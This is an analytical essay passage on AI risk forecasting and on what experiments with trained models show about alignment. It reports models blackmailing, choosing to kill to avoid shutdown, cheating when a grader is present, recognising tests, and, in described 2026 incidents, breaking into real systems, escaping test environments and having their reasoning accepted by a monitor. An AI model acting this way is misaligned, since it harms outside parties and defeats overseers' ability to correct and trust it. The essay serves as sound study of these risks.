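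### The Olympiad disagreement

Christiano and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about the tournament's Mathematical Olympiad question. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected more sudden jumps, and they looked for a near-term prediction on which their views would differ. In November 2021 Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025.

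Yudkowsky's forecast did better, but both men had thought AI was unlikely to succeed, with Yudkowsky giving it a 16% chance and Christiano 8%. Success was twice as probable on Yudkowsky's estimate, so someone who had thought their views of AI progress equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's a probability of 67%, and someone who had given it 20% should now give it 33%. If AI had failed, Christiano's view would have gained less, because failure was only 1.1 times as probable on his estimate (92% against 84%).

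The result is also weak evidence about catastrophe. None of MIRI's premises is about mathematics competitions, and an optimist who expected rapid progress would have gained as much credit from the gold medal as a pessimist. A fair tally of Yudkowsky's record would also include his failed early predictions. Still, 16% was about seven times the probability superforecasters gave a very similar question in 2022, when they had more recent evidence. Anyone who cites superforecasters' records as a reason to ignore Yudkowsky should count that forecast against them.

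### Cotra's chain about timelines

Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 is probably the best-known attempt to predict the arrival of advanced AI with an explicit model. She wrote it at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Karnofsky helped to run. It estimates when developers will be able to afford enough computation to train a transformative AI, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The amount available in a given year is

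effective computation = spending × computation per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

Cotra projected each of these factors forward and compared the product with the amount of computation she thought training would require. She estimated this requirement from several comparisons with biology. Most started from the computing power of a human brain, and one counted all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution. She weighted each comparison, so the model is a sequence of steps, one of which uses some cluster thinking.

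Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that Cotra's best guesses gave a 46% chance of enough computation by 2050. Cotra's own median was 2050, which she moved to 2040 in 2022.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, early 2026), Scott Alexander concluded that the model's structure had held up remarkably well. Progress did come largely from bigger data centres, and Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation. The odd biological comparisons mattered little because the extreme ones roughly cancelled out. But she had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Together with some smaller errors, this led her to expect effective computation to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, when it grew by a factor of 10.7.

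Small differences in a growth rate compound into large differences over time. Alexander describes Cotra's model as covering about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. Growth of 3.6 times a year covers that range in 22 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year covers it in 12. Correcting only Cotra's figure for algorithms would have given about 13 years. Alexander reports that a successor to her model gives 2030 for AGI, instead of 2043, with the newer growth rates.

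Cotra said that she spent the least time on this input. She relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, which found that the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she expected progress on a vague and general goal to be harder than progress on a narrow benchmark. The researcher Marius Hobbhahn criticised her for using single numbers for such inputs instead of ranges. With ranges, the model would have given more probability to very early dates. As it was, it gave less than 10% to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

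Another input, Cotra's estimate of how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain, has since drawn criticism. She put the gap at a factor of about 300. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* passes on an objection from David Schneider-Joseph, who noticed that she got this partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of her comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, although algorithms changed greatly in that time. Combining several perspectives doesn't help much if none of them changes with the thing being measured.

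Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method because he didn't trust the biological comparisons and expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such approach has appeared, though people dispute whether models that reason at length before answering count as one. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find a faster method first. He was right that 2050 was too late as a central estimate, even if the speedup came from deep learning itself.

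Karnofsky warned that one wrong number can ruin a long chain of estimates, such as Cotra's model. But people who gave that model little weight seem to have done worse. Hadshar put the superforecasters' own forecasts for spending, hardware and algorithms into the model, kept Cotra's figures for the rest, and got about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a median of 3.75%. They may have rejected Cotra's other assumptions or distrusted any calculation with such a strange result. They also expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but at least one run had already cost more by 2023.

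Nobody can score the 3.75% yet, because it concerns economic growth over decades. But the superforecasters' answers contained a mistake that an explicit model would have prevented. Transformative AI here meant a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. The superforecasters' median chance of such a year by 2100 was 3%, lower than their median for one by 2070. The experts' medians had a larger gap, with 10% by 2100 and 16% by 2070.

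### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky's own record includes an example that counts against cluster thinking. In 2012 he published a long criticism of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He argued that its scenario required more things to go wrong than it appeared to, and that developers could build AI as a tool that gave people answers without acting on its own. He also gave weight to the fact that AI experts seemed unconcerned.

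In a 2016 account of issues on which he had changed his mind, he explained why he had given up that last reason. He had guessed that experts had good grounds not to worry but weren't bothering to explain them. As he got to know people in the field and saw how they received Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he came to think no strong rebuttal existed. By then he considered the risk from advanced AI important enough to make it a priority for Open Philanthropy.

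Expert opinion is supposed to protect a cluster thinker from mistakes in an argument that she can't find herself. But Karnofsky was relying on arguments he only assumed experts had. He counted their silence as a separate perspective when it was mostly missing information, and partly for that reason, he spent several years giving less weight to an argument he later took seriously. Someone who had followed the argument step by step would have taken it seriously sooner.

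She might also have ended up with MIRI's near-certainty of catastrophe, which Karnofsky never adopted. He changed his mind as cluster thinkers recommend, after several kinds of evidence had shifted. The episode shows that he misjudged the experts, but nobody knows yet whether his later estimate of the risk is more accurate than his earlier one. He also came to rely more on explicit models. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he called Cotra's method the biggest influence on his view of timelines apart from his trust in other people.

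### From short-run accuracy to extinction

The tournament's organisers had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose long-range estimates to believe, but so far the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks have all been close to zero. This doesn't mean that all the estimates are equally good, because people who were very worried about AI and people who weren't had given similar answers to most of the short-run questions, so the outcomes could hardly favour either side.

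The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for questions that would separate the worried from the sceptics. They searched for the events before 2030 that would change their minds the most. In the Institute's report on the project, the worried group puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. To get from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need about five independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

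Forecasts of when AI will arrive are easier to score than forecasts of how dangerous it will be. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* accuses Open Philanthropy of badly estimating both when AI would arrive and how likely it was to ruin the world once it did. The first charge now has considerable evidence behind it, much of it from Cotra's own model. There is no comparable forecasting record for the second, because nobody has built the kind of AI it concerns. Someone who underestimated how quickly AI's abilities would grow may also have underestimated its dangers, but that needs a separate argument.

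These results are also hard to credit to one style. Cotra weighed several perspectives within a chain, and Carlsmith adjusted his premises for doubts that none of them covered. One participant in the tournament guessed that about an eighth of his group had copied Carlsmith's chain and put in their own numbers, so some of the answers that look like broad judgement came from multiplying six probabilities. To compare the styles properly, researchers would need to ask each forecaster for two answers to the same question, one from an explicit model and one after weighing everything else, and score both over many AI questions that resolve within a few years.

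## Whether evidence from trained models fills the gap

People who gave up the old system model can observe trained networks instead of imagining a replacement. These observations matter most for MIRI's third premise, that training doesn't reliably give an AI the intended goal. By late 2026 researchers had tested this premise in many ways, and well-informed people were drawing opposite conclusions from the results.

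### Alien drives or human failings

An online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists six kinds of behaviour in support of their claim that AIs "steer in alien directions that only mostly coincide with helpfulness". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and scheming. In a scenario that Anthropic invented, several models chose to kill a person to save themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". An update made ChatGPT sycophantic. The list ends with chatbots that drove users to delusion, psychosis and suicide. Yudkowsky and Soares think this behaviour is just what their theory predicts, and that it contradicts the theory that AIs are easy to make nice.

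Barnett and colleagues reply that everything on the list is distinctly human, noting that Hitler was a real person, and that the behaviours are rare in the models, as they are in people. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour making humans more intelligent, so Barnett and colleagues think the two should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to humans.

An online commenter, S.K., responded to this reply point by point with examples of AI behavior that is harder to call human. ChatGPT's GPT-4o model developed a persona obsessed with spirals and got users to post messages about it on Reddit. Grok adopted a MechaHitler persona after xAI instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and hardly anyone would respond to that instruction by playing Hitler. S.K. also argued that if AIs do have human drives, aligning them might be no easier than it would have been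 to stop Germans from embracing Nazism.

That last point seems the most important. No developer wanted any of the six behaviours, so the list supports the third premise wherever they came from, even if an AI learned blackmail from novels. But their origin affects what people should expect from a much more powerful AI. If its drives are roughly human, history offers some guidance about what power does to them, and most people wouldn't exterminate everyone even if they could. There is no such guidance for alien drives.

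### How far a behaviour should move an estimate

The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the behaviour is on one theory than on the other. Both sides instead ask which theory the behaviour fits. If a behaviour is twice as likely on the alarming theory as on the reassuring one, observing it doubles the odds of the alarming theory. Someone who gave that theory a 50% chance should then give it 67%, and someone who gave it 10% should give it 18%. Three independent pieces of evidence this strong would raise the second person's estimate from 10% to 47%.

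The appendix's six items aren't independent pieces of evidence, though. Training that rewards whatever users like probably caused both ChatGPT's flattery and some of the users' delusions. Yudkowsky and Soares also chose the items from an enormous number of conversations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong on the alarming theory and one in a million on the reassuring theory. A billion conversations would then contain about 100,000 bad ones or about 1,000, so anyone looking for six would find them under either theory. To tell the theories apart, we would need to know how often conversations go badly wrong, which a list of examples doesn't show.

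A sequence thinker would use such evidence to update the probability of the premise it concerns. Carlsmith gave a 40% probability to his premise that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. Evidence that is twice as likely if that premise is true as if it is false would raise this to 57%, and his overall estimate from about 5% to about 7%. The cluster thinker in the earlier invented example took the behaviour of existing models to imply a 20% risk. The same evidence would raise that to 33%, and her overall estimate from 42% to 45%, or from 11% to 15% if she had already dropped the abstract argument. She should also ask whether the evidence makes the abstract argument itself more believable, since it concerns one of that argument's premises.

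### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues took a model that had already had alignment training and fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further, on a narrow set of examples that taught it to write code full of security holes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model became immoral in general. It advised a bored user to try random expired medicines, suggested theft and violence as ways to make money, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In a later experiment, some of the same researchers trained a model to give the nineteenth-century names of birds, and it began to assert that a woman's proper place is in the home.

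The researchers call the first result emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), they discovered it by accident and could only loosely explain it, as a "malicious persona" learned from the code. Later researchers compared a network's internal activity when it was told to be evil and when it was told to be kind, and found that narrow training can shift the model towards the evil pattern. This fits the original finding that the model could write insecure code without becoming immoral elsewhere if the user said the code was for a cybersecurity class. The model seems to have learned what kind of character would write such code, which it could have learned only from human writing. So the result supports Barnett and colleagues' view of where bad behaviour comes from, but it also shows that developers can train for one thing and get something quite different.

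Yudkowsky, among others, thought this might be very good news. He had feared that training would produce good behaviour only in small areas, in an AI whose goals were otherwise unrelated to human ones. If a little bad training makes a model bad in general, a little good training might generalize too. Scott Alexander, in his Astral Codex Ten essay, calls this one little ray of hope. But a model that a few coding examples can corrupt isn't stable, and a more intelligent AI might settle on consistent principles that people don't like.

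The finding is also less clear-cut than it first appeared. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and training methods, but cites work in which the measured amount changed substantially when researchers scored identical answers with a different judge or threshold. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly trained models to misbehave and then to behave well. They reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Most of the models' apparent rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers controlled for the length of the answers. The hopeful reading relied on good behaviour spreading as easily as bad, so this result makes it somewhat less likely.

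Bad behaviour doesn't always spread, either. Alexander also describes an August 2026 experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, ones that rewarded cheating. The model cheated readily whenever something was grading it. On tests that didn't involve hacking or grading, it was no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But it would do such things if the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader obvious.

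### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

Anthropic had a practical reason to find out whether good behaviour spreads, because its Claude 4 models had blackmailed people in tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured how often an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in three invented situations, where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. They then tried several kinds of further training.

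| Training | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples, with better ethical reasoning in the answers | about 3% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about the same or lower |

The last row is the most informative. The advice came in ordinary conversations, whereas the tests put the model in a dilemma and let it act. The training set was also 28 times smaller than the largest set of direct examples. Yet the model trained on advice did as well on the tests and better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Direct training improved the test scores without improving the audits, which would mislead someone who relies on the tests to find problems. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's written statement of its values, the misalignment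 rate was 19%.

They also found that Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name. They suspect that Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in science fiction. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's values and on stories of admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

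Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) got a similar result by giving models the reasons first. They trained two models on identical preferences about cheese. Before that training, one model was given documents that attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other was given documents that attributed them to affordability. The first model then favoured pro-American policies, and the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the method reduced harmful behaviour by AIs facing shutdown from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another. Li and colleagues hadn't tested whether the effect survives reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

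These experiments count against the idea that training can produce good behaviour only in situations like those it covers. If learning to give good advice is, say, three times as likely to make an AI act well under the reassuring theory as under the alarming one, someone who gave each theory a 50% chance should lower the alarming one to 25%. But not all alignment training works so well. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it released, directly on situations like the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Kutasov and colleagues report that it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. They also don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. Good training can carry over to new situations, but developers can't yet count on it.

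### The incidents of 2026

All of those results come from experiments. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. Testers had given the models security exercises and told them they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access.

Anthropic had first blamed this mainly on the faulty set-up, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. After a closer look, it concluded that the models were misaligned: they interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they pursued the task recklessly. When researchers replayed the worst case, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model stopped by itself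 when it realised that its target was real, though in most replays it carried on. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task.

This supports some of MIRI's premises better than others. The models kept returning to their target and working around obstacles, as the first premise says capable AIs will. They also looked for money and passwords because these would help with the task, which is a small example of the second premise. But people had given them that target, so this is little evidence of alien goals. It is also a very human failing to talk oneself into believing that a convenient action is harmless. A powerful AI with that failing could still be extremely dangerous, even if it only wanted to finish its work.

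Cheating has become rarer in the best models. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which gave models 25 chances to cheat in different settings. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a cheating rate of 0.8% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had a rate of 4.1%, while models from several other developers had rates above 10%. Gray Swan warns that small rates add up. At 0.8%, an agent with a hundred independent chances to cheat would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once.

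### Christiano's warning

Christiano (2026) said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" in a lecture in Toronto on 9 November 2026 (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). By takeover he means that AIs pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that even a US president who wanted to stop them couldn't. He thinks many people would probably die, though not necessarily everyone. He would put the chance of takeover at about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but he hopes the real chance is much lower because they won't go that fast.

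He reasons that training rewards high scores, so it produces models that seek high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He adds that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. His main example is an incident from July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fakti's *Paul Christiano*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 took part. Christiano thinks the episode followed nearly the same course as an attempted takeover would, except mainly that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. A sceptic can accept all of this and reply that the whole dispute is about those two missing elements.

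He also expects much faster progress. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports his example of a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. The share AI could do acceptably rose from under 2% to around 40% in a year. After AI's advances in mathematics in October, he raised his estimated probability of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds.

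Christiano used to sound calmer about AI risk. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In a much-cited post summarised by the Longterm Wiki, he put the overall probability of AI takeover at 22%. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he estimated a 15% chance of very powerful AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. Infobae reports that in September 2026 he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three.

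These figures are closer than they look. If Christiano had applied the 22% to AI arriving by 2030, the risk by that year would have been 0.15 × 0.22, or about 3%. He could move from there to his 15% risk within three years without thinking such AI any more dangerous, if he gave it about a 68% chance of arriving in that time. In November he gave a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow a government would exist within a year. The same chance in each of three years comes to about 70%. This calculation is rough because the 22% also allowed for the possibility that nobody ever builds such AI. But it fits the impression of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who wrote in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that the picture was remarkably close to the one Christiano might have given in 2016, except for the timing.

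So his warning is better evidence that powerful AI is near than that trained models are more dangerous than he expected. He says that we have no quantitative model or set of similar cases for calculating the risk, and that any number is a subjective opinion. A cluster thinker can count his opinion, but if she has already counted the July incident, she should avoid counting it again as part of his opinion.

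Other specialists became less worried after studying trained models. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his probability of extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no more progress on alignment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough, arguing that models trained on human writing already understand human values fairly well. Both men reached these views before the summer's incidents, and extinction is a narrower outcome than takeover. Garriga-Alonso also stressed what models learn from human text, while Christiano stresses what they learn when developers then reward them for results. How dangerous trained models become may depend largely on which kind of training influences their goals more.

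### Before and after an AI could win

Pessimists can discount any reassuring observation because every model so far has been too weak to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares say the central difficulty of alignment is the gap between "before" an AI can defeat people and "after". S.K. adds that no existing model could survive without humans, so none would gain anything by destroying them.

Scott Alexander illustrates the point in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker had compared alignment to aviation safety, in which engineers find and fix one fault after another. Alexander imagines Decker as a slave of slow-witted demons who beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape. He soon stops doing either. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him, give them great strength and trust them because he has behaved so well. The story shows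 that obedience under supervision can be a worthless guide to behaviour once supervision ends. But Decker already wanted to be free when he arrived in Hell, and the beatings changed only what he did. The argument for AI risk depends on whether training changes what an AI wants or only what it does, which the story does not establish.

How much weight good behaviour by weak AIs deserves depends on how likely misbehaviour was. Suppose a weak model would misbehave with 60% probability if the alarming theory is true and 30% if the reassuring one is. Someone who gives the alarming theory a 50% chance should move to 67% after seeing misbehaviour and to 36% after seeing good behaviour. If the probabilities are instead 10% and 1%, she should move to 91% after misbehaviour but only to 48% after good behaviour. So pessimists can consistently treat rare misbehaviour as strong evidence and good behaviour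 as weak evidence. But they can't count misbehaviour as evidence for their theory and good behaviour as no evidence at all, and the more likely they thought misbehaviour was, the more its absence counts against their theory.

Good behaviour would be almost no evidence of safety if models were waiting for a chance to misbehave. The incidents of 2026 suggest that current models aren't, since the ones involved were reckless and didn't try to hide what they did. But a model can behave differently later without planning to. The version of Claude that cheated only when something was grading it had learned different habits for different situations, and nobody has trained or tested an AI in a situation where it could actually take over. Models can also recognise tests, and in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* the researcher Neel Nanda describes one that scored 0% for misalignment for that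 reason.

Barnett and colleagues answer that AIs will pass through a middle stage, which they compare to using genetic engineering to make each generation of people more intelligent. The enhanced people might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but by then others would have had generations to notice and correct problems. They say the same process made OpenAI's models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

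AI already seems to be at such a stage, since models can break into real companies but can't take over the world. Anthropic's simulated reconstructions of the incidents show how well correction has been working. In one, the exercise had no permitted solution, and researchers recorded how often a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system. In another, they recorded how often a model tried to escape its test environment. The models appear roughly from oldest to newest.

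| Claude model | Severely harmful action | Attempted escape |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Escape attempts fell sharply, which supports Barnett and colleagues. Severely harmful actions also fell after Mythos 5 but were still more common in the two newest models than in Opus 4.6, though Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact order. Anthropic had been using the methods of Kutasov and colleagues since before Opus 4.6, so those methods didn't prevent harmful actions from becoming more common again in Mythos 5. The newer models acted harmfully only after saying that their surroundings were fake, which was true in these exercises.

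The intermediate stage helps only if people notice problems in time and their corrections still work on more capable models. Anthropic's pre-release tests didn't show how badly Mythos 5 could behave. One of the monitoring systems it later tried on the records would have missed the worst incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Anthropic published its first account in July, revised the diagnosis in September and still hadn't found a single root cause. Developers could repeat that process many times over ten years, but they might have time for only a few more rounds if Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is about right.
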